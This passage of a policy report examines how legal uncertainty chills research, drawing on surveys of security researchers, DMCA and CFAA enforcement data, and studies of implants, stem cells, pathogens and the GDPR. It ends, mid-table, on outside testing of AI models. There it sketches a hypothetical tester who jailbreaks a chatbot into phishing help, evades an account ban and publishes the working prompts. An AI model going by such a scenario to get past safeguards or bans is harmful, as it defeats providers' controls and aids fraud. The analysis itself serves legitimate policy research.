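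The evidence supports a modest fall in reading and searching about sensitive topics after the leak, but the size is uncertain. On Wikipedia, the sudden drop caused by fear could be from about 3 percentage points, measured against less sensitive terrorism articles, to 24, measured against infrastructure articles. The low end may be too low, because some readers may have avoided the less sensitive terrorism articles as well. Penney's middle figure of about 10 points is a reasonable guess, but his claim of a long-term effect is weak.

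### Using the method for AI work

These percentages should not be used directly as response shares in an estimate for AI. Penney doubts that fear of prosecution explains his results, since he knew of no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. He thinks people were reacting to being watched. Someone testing a company's chatbot without permission may not mind the company seeing her prompts, but she cannot tell whether a court would call them unauthorised access. The closer parallel in AI would be people who stop asking a chatbot about sensitive subjects after learning that its maker reads the logs.

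Wikipedia readers also have less at stake than safety researchers. Someone who skips an article loses only a few minutes' reading, so even a slight fear can deter them. They can also look up the subject elsewhere, which Penney could not observe. A safety researcher has more reason to carry on, because she may have spent months on a project and may need the publication for her career. But she is also more likely to get into trouble, because she publishes under her own name, often about a company with lawyers. The first difference makes researchers harder to deter than Wikipedia readers and the second makes them easier to deter, so the Wikipedia figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit for research.

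AI research also produces far smaller numbers than Wikipedia traffic. Suppose researchers publish 40 papers a month on testing other companies' models, with each paper appearing independently and no underlying growth. The monthly total would typically vary by about six through chance alone. With 17 months of data before the event and 15 after, as in Penney's study, a sudden drop would have to be about nine papers a month, or more than a fifth, for an interrupted time series analysis to detect it reliably. A true drop of 10% would probably go undetected. Detection is harder in a fast-growing field because the trend is also uncertain.

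Papers also appear long after researchers decide to start a project. If a company threatened a tester in March and other researchers abandoned their projects, the resulting papers might not have been due until the autumn or the following year, so a test for a drop in March would find nothing. The number of bug reports and new code repositories would change sooner.

Choosing comparison items is also harder, because researchers can switch to them. Suppose that testers run 100 projects a year on a company's chatbot and 100 on open-weight models on their own machines. If the company sues someone and ten projects move from the chatbot to open-weight models, the totals become 90 and 110. An analyst who treats the open-weight projects as unaffected would conclude that the lawsuit prevented 20 projects, when testers moved ten and dropped none.

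## What security researchers report under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law

Another way to measure a chilling effect is to ask people what they gave up and why. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software and devices, have answered such questions several times.

In the most famous threat against security researchers, in 2001, the record industry threatened a Princeton group under the DMCA after it found ways to defeat technology meant to protect digital music. The researchers withdrew a paper that a conference had already accepted and presented the work elsewhere that August, a delay of a few months. Opponents of reform replied that such stories were only anecdotes. When the US Copyright Office considered an exemption for security research, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that the exemption's supporters had put "very little in the record"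 to show that the law was stopping good-faith testing. It added that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers.

For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues asked companies for permission to test their products, and asked researchers what legal worries had stopped them from doing.

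### Asking 75 companies for permission

The team recruited four established researchers: a senior and a junior professor at different universities, and two independent researchers, one in the United States and one in the European Union. It randomly divided makers of consumer electronics and software among them and chose one product from each company. The researchers emailed 75 companies, with a combined revenue of more than $1.5 trillion, for permission to test the product. About half the emails mentioned section 1201 of the DMCA. When a company did not answer, three of the four researchers sent a registered letter to its legal department. They answered companies' questions with prepared text and avoided phone calls to treat every company similarly.

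| Outcome | Academics | Independents |
|---|---|---|
| Company gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Company refused | 5 | 0 |
| Company replied but never decided | 7 | 3 |
| Company ignored both email and letter | 8 | 15 |
| **Cases analysed** | **33** | **20** |
| Left out: the team ended the exchange, usually over a phone call | 5 | 1 |
| Left out: no reply to the email, and no letter sent or delivered | 0 | 16 |
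| **All companies asked** | **38** | **37** |

Among the 53 cases analysed, academics got permission 39% of the time and independents 10%, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.028). The gap is about as wide across all 75 companies, at 34% and 5%. The letters do not explain the gap either, since companies answered 26 of the academics' 38 emails and 6 of the independents' 37.

The comparison still rests on four people, and a company may have reacted to a particular name or publication record. Of the academics' 33 companies, 15 had a published policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy agreed somewhat more often. Privately owned companies also agreed more often, but they made up a larger share of the independents' list. The first difference would favor the academics and the second the independents, though neither policy nor ownership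 had a statistically significant link to agreement. Mentioning the DMCA made no significant difference, and the paper's counts conflict on whether it helped or hurt.

The researchers obtained less freedom than the 15 grants suggest, because only two came without conditions. Four companies wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. One company that refused said it would not waive its DMCA rights through a "blanket request". As for the trade group's claim about procedures, 18 of the 53 companies had a public policy on reporting flaws.

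Even a company that would never sue has reason to ignore a request, because granting permission would give up a possible legal claim for little in return. The experiment therefore measures how rarely companies will remove a researcher's legal uncertainty, not how much research that uncertainty stops. Asking permission first is a common precaution, and a respondent to the team's survey wrote that researchers should "always get written consent before doing anything". An independent researcher who followed that advice could not have studied 35 of the 37 products in this sample.

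Researchers seldom ask for permission, perhaps because a refusal could make the project harder to defend. The team had trouble finding people willing to send the requests. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part and then withdrew. Two of the three withdrew because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with or that helped fund their work. A survey limited to legal risk would miss this fear because it did not concern a statute.

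### Asking researchers what they avoided

The survey team collected names from archives of mailing lists about security flaws and invited 1,369 people. Of these, 158 opened the survey page, 139 said they studied security flaws, and 110 answered enough questions to be included. The invitation described a study of the challenges researchers face and did not mention law.

People asked only whether legal worries ever put them off a project may say yes to be agreeable, or because the question reveals the survey's purpose. The team therefore listed five possible reasons for not studying a product, in random order, and respondents moved a slider to show how far they agreed with each. One reason was "concerns with legal challenges". The other four, called distractors, were an unpopular product, work that would take too long, a lack of data, and a lack of computing power. The distractors hid the survey's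 purpose and showed how readily respondents agreed with any reason.

Nearly a quarter of respondents strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target, 1.5 times the average for the other reasons, which were distractors (p = 0.034). For 14%, law was the only reason they strongly agreed with. More people also strongly disagreed about law (40, against an average of 35.5 for the distractors), so legal risk seems to be decisive for some researchers and irrelevant to many others. A test comparing the full range of answers found no significant difference between law and the distractors, so the finding depends on the people who answered at the extremes.

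| Answer in the 2017 survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Had dropped or changed a project because of that fear | 53% of those who had feared it, or about 26% of everyone |
| Agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target | over 38% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been sued | 2 people |

The 26% and the 38% should be closer, since both describe people whose plans changed for legal reasons. The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had put them off a target. Someone who rules out a company known for its lawyers may see that as ordinary planning and never feel afraid. Conversely, 31% of those who had feared legal action went ahead anyway.

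Half of the respondents who had received a threat strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from pursuing a target, about twice the share in the whole sample. Another 29% of those threatened strongly disagreed. The higher rate of agreement fits Penney's ranking, in which a personal threat has the strongest effect, but it could also arise because people who choose risky targets receive more threats and have more occasions to abandon a target.

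In the written comments, more than 15 people reported stopping work on a target. Some finished their research but hid it, including one who "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another who destroyed the notes. Others published anonymously or passed their findings to a journalist. Counting all of these as lost projects makes an estimate too high, because the anonymous findings still reached the public. The hidden flaws are probably the greatest loss, since the researchers had already done the work and users never benefited.

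### What interviews add

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, interviewed 20 researchers for a report published in April 2018. Half were academics, according to CDT's announcement, which appears in Schneier on Security's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018). Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that nearly half of the interviewees said the DMCA posed a significant legal risk to their work. Most of those who mentioned the law were sure they could tell when a project might involve it, but few were confident that they knew what it then allowed.

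The interviewees also interpreted the same contracts differently. Some avoided any product with terms of service, believing that a breach could lead to prosecution under the CFAA. Others thought such terms were unenforceable and carried on. Two people with the same legal exposure can therefore have very different response shares. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes milder adjustments, such as adding a note to network scans to explain their purpose, or collecting as little data as possible. These adjustments also make a project safer for third parties, so counting them as pure loss would be wrong.

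CDT found its interviewees by asking the first few to suggest others, a method that tends to select people who know one another and share the same stories. "Nearly half" of the 20 interviewees is about nine people.

New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* says that its Open Technology Institute, which tests consumer products, limited what it tested and published because of possible penalties under the CFAA and the DMCA.

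The largest interview study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), draws on 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States, who discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. It also includes eight professionals, among them lawyers, who have together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews totaled 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by the advocacy group disclose.io.

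In a summary of the study, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants named contract law far more often than any other source of risk. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the UK Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Breaching an online service's terms usually leads to small damages, but a researcher who tests the service may be almost certain to breach them, while prosecution is unlikely. The company whose flaws she is about to publish can also bring a contract claim itself. Participants said that a threat was costly and disruptive even when its legal basis was doubtful and the company never followed it up.

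In *Above the Parapets*, participants described abandoning projects, avoiding whole research areas and keeping flaws to themselves. Several had stockpiled undisclosed flaws, and three had received offers of large sums for theirs. One who refused had considered accepting because the money would have let the whole family move to a safer neighbourhood. Others continued despite the risk, often because they saw research as a public service or felt a duty to report what they had found. A count of abandoned projects would leave out the stockpiled flaws, because the research that found them went ahead.

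Evidence from 2017 and 2026 conflicts on how well universities protect researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that academics were harder to intimidate because their university's lawyers would defend them. Pisaniello and colleagues report more negative than positive experiences with institutional lawyers, and researchers who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Both findings may be right. Companies answer a professor's email more readily, but the professor's university may not support the project after a legal threat.

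None of this gives a rate, because Park and Thomas chose people who had encountered legal risk. Even if most of them worried about it, that would not show how common the worry is among security researchers. In the public call for interviewees, *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked for both good and bad experiences, and for cases where someone thought seriously about legal risk and "nothing more came of it". This widens the range of stories but does not make them representative. The order of the laws also depends on how many participants worked in each country.

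### What people do after a threat

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a small survey, seems at first to contradict the others. Its respondents were 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, and about half of each group had received a legal threat. Of those threatened, 63% did not retract or change their work, and 73% consulted a lawyer.

These figures describe finished or nearly finished work. By the time a company's letter arrives, the researcher has already put months into the project and can lose only the publication, so continuing looks better than starting would have. The figures therefore don't show whether she would begin another project. In the same survey, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had never received one. That question covered threats from criminals as well as from lawyers, so the 44% doesn't measure the chilling effect of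 the law alone.

Some respondents said their employers ordered a retraction to avoid fighting a lawsuit. Others said they backed down because they had no lawyer to tell them how serious the threat was. One, whose company did not want to deal with legal intimidation, delayed publication for lack of support.

In 2017, 22% of surveyed researchers reported a legal threat, compared with 52% in 2026. This is not evidence that threats have become more common, because the two surveys recruited people differently. The 2017 team emailed a list of people and did not mention law. Doe and Whittaker advertised openly for a survey about threats, and they expected people who had received one to be more eager to answer.

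### How often anyone enforces these laws

Lawsuits that reach a judge are rare. Asay (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, searched the legal database Westlaw for every opinion in which a court applied section 1201. He found 209 between late 1998 and early 2022, or about nine a year. Only 17 came from appeal courts, and nearly half of the 209 concerned software. The count includes cases whether or not the defendant was doing research.

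Court opinions are a poor measure of how often researchers get into trouble because most disputes never produce one. In the 2017 survey, 22% of the 110 respondents had received a threat and two had been sued, or about 12 people threatened for every one sued. Public lists of incidents also miss most threats. The disclose.io archive *Research Threats* contained 75 confirmed incidents worldwide in July 2026, while respondents to the 2017 survey alone had received about 24 threats, even if each threatened person had received only one.

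Researchers can reasonably fear a lawsuit even when lawsuits are rare, because a single one can be ruinous. Plaintiffs win most section 1201 cases. Many defendants are individuals who never respond, and courts then rule against them by default, often with damages in the millions. A researcher with a lawyer would probably do better, but enforcement is so rare that the law remains uncertain, and the lawyer would find it hard to say how much better. Section 1201 has always had exemptions for security testing and encryption research, but Asay found that they almost never appear in court opinions, which he attributes to their narrow drafting.

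### Whether fear fell when the rules changed

Two changes should have reduced researchers' fear of these laws. The first was a temporary exemption for security research from the ban on bypassing technical protections. The Librarian of Congress granted it in 2015 on the Copyright Office's advice, and it took effect for most products a year later. It now covers good-faith research on a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Someone who buys a smart lock can therefore test it without the maker's permission, but testing a company's live service still requires the company's permission. In 2024 the Office declined to add an exemption for testing AI models.

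Asay lists several weaknesses in exemptions of this kind. Each exemption lasts three years, and a research project can take longer. The exemptions cover getting past a lock but not making or distributing tools to do so. A researcher who publishes her code along with her findings may therefore still be at risk.

The second change came in May 2022, when the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors or foreign police, and a later administration can withdraw it.

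After the exemption, CDT's interviewees still treated the DMCA as a major risk, and eight years later participants told Pisaniello and colleagues that the exemption had not fully removed their worries. This is weak evidence that the exemption failed, because neither study has a measurement from before 2015 for comparison. Fear may have fallen a lot and still been common.

The evidence on whether the charging policy has reassured researchers is mixed. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports a popular belief that the remaining risks of studying software and online platforms are purely civil. If researchers do believe this, their fear of prosecution has fallen, partly because of the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling the year before the policy. But Park and Thomas's participants still mentioned the CFAA more than any other statute. Some of the incidents they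 described are decades old, so they may have mentioned it because of past experiences. Participants also doubted that improvements based on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance would last. If researchers expect a policy to be withdrawn, it will reassure them less about a three-year project than about a short one.

The *Research Threats* archive lists four incidents in the second half of 2021 and seven in the four years after May 2022. The policy may not explain the drop, because volunteers maintain the list and may have updated it less often. The policy also doesn't cover most of the later incidents. Columbus, Ohio, sued a researcher who had told reporters what was in data stolen from the city. A German court fined a programmer €3,000 after he reported a flaw in a company's software. In May 2026 Microsoft mentioned possible cooperation with law enforcement after a researcher published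 unpatched Windows flaws. Many in the field took this as a threat, and Microsoft then said it did not intend to pursue legal action solely for legitimate research.

A fair test would have repeated the 2017 questions before and after each rule change. If the share of researchers put off by legal concerns fell while the shares put off by time, data and computing power stayed level, the new rule would be a plausible cause. The later studies each asked different questions and chose their respondents differently.

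### From survey answers to a response share

People who care about legal risk are more likely to answer questions about it. The 2017 team did not tell the people it invited what the study was about, but only 8% of them ended up in the analysis, and nobody knows whether the other 92% had similar experiences. If researchers with no legal trouble were more likely to ignore the email, the true share who have avoided a target could be far below 38%.

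Surveys tend to miss people who have left the field, which pushes the estimate the other way, toward understating deterrence. The 2017 invitations went to people who had been active on specialist mailing lists in recent years. A student who chose a safer thesis, or a tester who took another job after a threat, was less likely to be on those lists. The researchers who remain are probably the hardest to frighten, which may also help explain why most respondents to the 2026 survey did not change their work after a threat.

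"Ever avoided a target" also differs from the share of targets avoided. If a researcher considers n projects over her career and drops each one with probability r, the chance that she ever drops one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a researcher considers 20 projects, a 38% chance of ever dropping one implies only a 2.4% chance of dropping any given project (r). With five projects, r is 9%. The formula assumes that everyone is equally cautious and that each decision is independent. If a minority repeatedly avoids risky targets, the average share dropped will be higher. It would be better to ask researchers how many projects they seriously considered in the past twelve months and how many they dropped for legal reasons.

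The same arithmetic gives a rough check on whether researchers' fear is out of proportion to the risk. If each researcher did 20 projects, the 22% who had ever received a threat correspond to a risk of about 1.2% per project, and the 2% who had been sued to about 0.1%. A researcher who expects a threat about once in 80 projects is close to the reported rate, while one who expects a lawsuit that often overestimates the risk roughly twelvefold.

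The surveys also don't establish that the avoided work was lawful. Someone who decided not to break into a hospital's network could truthfully agree that legal concerns had kept her from a target, even though the law had worked as intended. Such cases are probably uncommon among the 2017 respondents, who mostly studied products, but the figure for a chilling effect on lawful work must be somewhat lower than the figure for avoidance.

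Researchers who avoid one target usually study another. Respondents to the 2017 survey said they stayed away from companies with a reputation for threats, which leaves them time to examine other companies' products. The total number of flaws found may hardly change. The loss then falls on customers of the companies most willing to threaten, because those companies' products get less outside scrutiny than their rivals'. Measuring this loss would require comparing how many outsiders test each company's products, since a count of projects across the whole field would show almost none of it.

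## What liability, privacy and research rules did to measured output

A third way to measure a chilling effect is to count what a field produces, such as papers, patents or new products. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which works only if the affected and comparison groups would have changed alike without the rule.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a court ruling raises doubts about testing chatbots but not about testing image generators. Researchers published 100 papers on each in the year before the ruling, and 90 on chatbots and 120 on image generators in the year after. If chatbot papers would otherwise have grown as much as image generator papers, there would have been 120 of them, so the estimated effect of the ruling is a loss of 30 papers, or 25%. Comparing only chatbot papers before and after the ruling would give a loss of 10%.

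The assumption fails if the two fields were already on different trends before the ruling, which an analyst can check by comparing earlier years. It also fails if people move from one field to the other because of the ruling, as when testers in the earlier example switched to open-weight models. The comparison then overstates the loss.

Counts of output do not show why output fell, so attributing each loss below to unclear law, compliance costs, a ban or lost funding requires judgement.

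### Lawsuits against implant suppliers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. Surgeons began to find that the implants broke up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

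Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont refused to sell materials for any permanent implant, and that Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped doing so in 1992. About 60% of the suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to supply implant makers, citing fear of product liability suits as their main reason. The suppliers' withdrawal was a chilling effect because selling the materials was lawful, and courts had long protected suppliers whose ordinary materials were not themselves defective.

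Galasso and Luo measured its consequences with American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared narrow technical categories made up mostly of implants with all other device categories. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failure of those products could explain a decline by itself. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, the average implant category received 0.56 fewer patents a year, or 36% fewer, than it would have if the gap between the groups had stayed the same. The shortfall grew steadily until 1995.

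Galasso and Luo's averages imply that implant patenting rose from about 0.65 to 0.98 patents per category per year, while other categories rose from about 1.17 to 2.06. The 36% decline is measured against the level implants would have reached if they had gained as many patents as the other categories, about 0.89 a year. If they had instead grown by the same percentage, 76%, they would have reached about 1.14, and the shortfall would be only 14%. Galasso and Luo report that models of proportional change also show a large decline, but anyone citing the 36% should know that it assumes equal absolute gains.

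Several checks support the link to the suppliers. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of the highest-risk implants fell by about half relative to other high-risk devices. Galasso and Luo calculate that at most 17% of the effect came from firms that patented both implants and other devices moving their research from implants to the other devices.

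The suppliers' patenting of plastics used in implants did not decline significantly, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for those plastics. Galasso and Luo kept both findings in the published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). A study of only the suppliers facing the lawsuits would have missed the harm to their customers.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, testing or making an implant. Four or five years later, patenting by American implant firms returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. It did not rise above that level afterwards, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. The exemption may not explain the whole recovery, since device makers had also looked for new materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

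Galasso and Luo write that both risk and uncertainty rose after 1990, and do not try to separate them. The cost of defending lawsuits probably mattered more than doubt about the law. DuPont's record suggested that a supplier would eventually win, but a few thousand dollars of sales did not justify a $40 million defense. The 1998 law mainly let suppliers have cases dismissed early. They invoked it in five cases in its first 18 years and won all five. Uncertainty still played some part, because nobody had expected mass lawsuits against a supplier of raw materials, and other suppliers could not tell which product would fail next.

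### When more liability means more innovation

Doctors' liability for malpractice had the opposite effect. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that laws limiting doctors' liability were associated with a significant fall in medical device patenting. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at about 14% where a cap applied. Their data, described in *Physician liability and medical innovation*, link state reforms to the home states of inventors from 1985 to 2005.

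The proposed explanation is that doctors who fear being sued buy devices that make mistakes less likely, so a cap on damages reduces demand for those devices by reducing that fear. The effect was strongest in the medical fields where malpractice claims were most likely, which fits this explanation. The caps did not seem to change the number of inventions of the highest or lowest quality.

The two results are compatible because doctors and plastics suppliers had different ways to reduce their risk. A doctor could buy a safer device, but DuPont could not make Vitek's implants safer. It could protect itself only by leaving the market or demanding contracts that shifted the cost to its customers. The options of the hypothetical AI developer in the earlier table likewise depended on how far testing would protect it in court.

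A cap on damages lowers the average award and also makes awards more predictable, so the tort-reform figures cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of cost either. They do show that reducing legal risk does not necessarily increase innovation. An estimate for AI that counts only the innovation lost to liability would miss the demand for safety tools that liability creates.

Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), examined actual lawsuits against leading device firms rather than the threat of lawsuits. The defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did their rivals in the same device category. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

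The rivals' retreat could be a chilling effect, since they held back products although they were not the ones being sued. But a lawsuit can also reveal that a type of device is dangerous, and holding back a dangerous product is the deterrence the law intends. The measured effect also depends on which outputs the analyst counts. Patent counts alone would have suggested that the lawsuits had no effect. Similarly, a count of AI research papers could miss a fall in model releases.

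### Stem cells and dangerous pathogens

American rules on stem-cell research changed federal funding for work that remained legal. In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because obtaining the cells destroys embryos. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited funding proposals, but the incoming Bush administration put them on hold. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money only for work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could study new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from federally funded research.

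*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted later papers citing 16 landmark papers on human embryonic stem cells. It used RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also dates from a 1998 breakthrough in the United States, as the comparison field, partly because laboratories rarely moved between the two subjects. In each field it compared American authors with foreign ones, so the estimate shows how far American stem-cell research fell behind foreign work, beyond any gap in RNA interference.

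American follow-on research fell 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–03. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

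These percentages probably overstate how much work Americans gave up. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field, and foreign growth widens the gap even if no American drops a project. The gap also depends on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues distrusted research on animal and adult stem cells as a comparison because scientists could easily switch to it. When they used it anyway, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. Switching would have made the gap look larger, so the smaller gap suggests that American work on other stem cells was slipping as well.

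The drop in papers in 2001 is the best evidence here that uncertainty by itself can reduce research. Furman and colleagues put the delay between starting a project and publishing it at six months to a year, so most papers published in 2001 came from projects that began before the August decision. The NIH had not yet funded any of this research, so scientists had lost no grants. They faced a disputed election, then a government review whose outcome they could not predict. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty, rather than the policy itself, may have discouraged scientists.

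Work fell further after the decision ended the uncertainty, so the later losses probably came mostly from the limits on funding and the cost of separate laboratories. Most of the approved cell lines were also contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for treatments. The uncertainty in 2001 was about future grants, and none of the scientists faced prosecution for carrying on with private money.

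Research on dangerous pathogens shows how funding can hide the harm a rule does to research. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with agents such as anthrax, and how. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University analysed papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus published before and after the laws. Both the number of papers and the number of researchers writing them grew after 2002.

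Casman told *The Scientist* ("Biosecurity laws hobble research") that scientists had published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002, and 3 afterwards. According to CMU Portugal's "Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act", the cost of such research rose two- to fivefold, and biosecurity laws also restricted international collaboration.

The laws may explain only part of this. If the number of papers rose while the ratio of papers to funding fell from 17 to 3, funding must have grown more than fivefold. Money that arrives so quickly pays for new buildings, equipment and training before it produces papers, so the ratio would have fallen for a while without any new law. The part the laws did cause seems to come from the cost of complying with known requirements. Uncertainty may have deterred some scientists from entering the field, but probably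 not many, since the number of authors grew.

### Apps after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the business is based, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

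The GDPR applies so widely that the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did 37.7% to 50% of those from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. This could mean that the GDPR drove out developers around the world, or equally that something else was removing apps everywhere.

A reply published by the University of Oxford (2022) points to Google's own removals as a cause of the losses from its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps must be compatible with newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large purge of outdated apps. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, and had been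 losing them at a similar rate before it. The GDPR should therefore get little credit or blame for the disappearance of a third of the apps in Google's store.

The fall in new apps is more convincing, because the number also dropped by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. The number began to fall on both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think that developers were anticipating the GDPR, but a market that had run out of easy ideas would produce the same pattern. In 2020, Google's store was still gaining only about 60,000 new apps a quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the law. Such a long decline could be either a permanent effect of the law or the result of a maturing market.

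The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. In the earlier example, authors dropped the projects worth least to them because they knew what each was worth. App developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so discouraging half of them also removed many future successes. Early-stage research is often just as unpredictable, and an estimate that assumes people drop only minor projects may understate the loss.

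Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. Asked about the challenges of complying, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% not knowing the rules in detail. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had removed several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation".

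The survey suggests that known costs caused most of the damage, while uncertainty contributed for perhaps a third of developers. That share is rough because the survey reached only developers who were still in business, and because not knowing the details of a rule is different from facing a rule whose meaning nobody knows. Some of the lost apps were also ones the law targeted. Of the apps that asked for sensitive data, 29.7% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. Where the GDPR stopped developers from collecting data unlawfully, the loss was intended deterrence.

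### Patents that scientists ignored

Critics of patents on human genes had a similar fear, that scientists would avoid patented genes because the patent owners might sue them. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later research and product development.

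In *View from the Bench* (2005), John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen asked academic biomedical scientists about patents, which had rarely stopped their projects. The scientists had more trouble getting research materials from other laboratories, and few of them checked whether a patent covered their work. A legal risk does not deter people who do not notice it, so a rule that looks threatening on paper can have a response share close to zero. Security researchers are more likely to know about the risk, because a company whose product they have criticised has a reason to tell them about the law.

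### Separating doubt from cost

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, a study needs an event that changes how clear a rule is without changing the duties it imposes. For example, a regulator might publish guidance confirming the interpretation that most lawyers already recommended. Compliance costs the same as before, so if activity covered by the guidance then grows faster than similar activity outside it, the difference is an estimate of how much activity the uncertainty had suppressed. When a court agrees to hear a case that could overturn a settled interpretation, uncertainty rises immediately, but duties stay the same until the ruling.

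Among the studies here, only the stem-cell figures for 2001 come close to isolating the effect of uncertainty, and they cover a single year and concern doubts about funding. The 1998 exemption for implant suppliers both clarified the law and made lawsuits cheaper, and the GDPR introduced new duties along with uncertainty about what they meant. The results for these two are therefore better evidence about the total effect of a legal change than about uncertainty alone.

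The sizes below therefore need adjusting before anyone uses them in an estimate for an AI rule.

| Study | Rule or event | Outcome | Size | Duration | Closeness to AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Lawsuits against material suppliers from 1990 | Implant patents | −36%, or about −14% if measured against equal percentage growth | Until four or five years after the 1998 exemption | Close for companies that host or supply many small AI developers and earn little from each |
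| Galasso and Luo, implants | The same lawsuits | Patents on plastics | No significant change | None | Close for large suppliers with many other customers |
| Galasso and Luo, tort reform | State caps on malpractice damages | Medical instrument patents | About −14% where liability fell | While a cap applied | Close for AI tools that help professionals avoid mistakes |
| Galasso and Luo, device lawsuits | Lawsuits against device makers | New products; patents | Fewer products in the same category; no fall in patents | Unclear | Close for AI companies whose rivals are in court |
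| Furman and colleagues | Limits on US stem-cell funding, and the doubt before them | American follow-on papers | −51% in 2001, −59% in 2002–03, −29% in 2004–07 | About six years | Distant, except for research that depends on public grants |
| Dias and colleagues | US laws on dangerous pathogens | Anthrax papers per $1 million | From 17 to 3, partly because funding surged | After 2002 | Moderate for safety research that needs controlled access |
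| Janßen and colleagues | GDPR | New apps | −47%, with no unaffected group | Still low in 2020 | Close for small developers facing a broad new AI law |
| Sampat and Williams | Patents on human genes | Later research and products | No important effect on average | None | Moderate for legal risks that owners rarely enforce |
| Walsh, Cho and Cohen | Patents on research inputs | Academic projects stopped | Few | None | Moderate for researchers unaware of the law |

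## Outside testing of AI models under terms of service and unclear law

There is less evidence on outsiders who test AI models than on security researchers. Most of it consists of company contracts, reports of closed accounts, and testimony from researchers who asked the US government for legal protection. It also mixes several fears, so an estimate has to start with what a tester risks at each step of her work.

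### What each step of a test may breach

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company's chatbot will help write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. She opens an account and writes a script that sends 5,000 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. The company closes her account. She opens another with a different card and phone number, finishes the test and publishes the prompts that worked.

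| Step | Contract term she may break | Law she may have to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account | The promise to follow the company's usage policy | Fraud law, if she gives a false identity |
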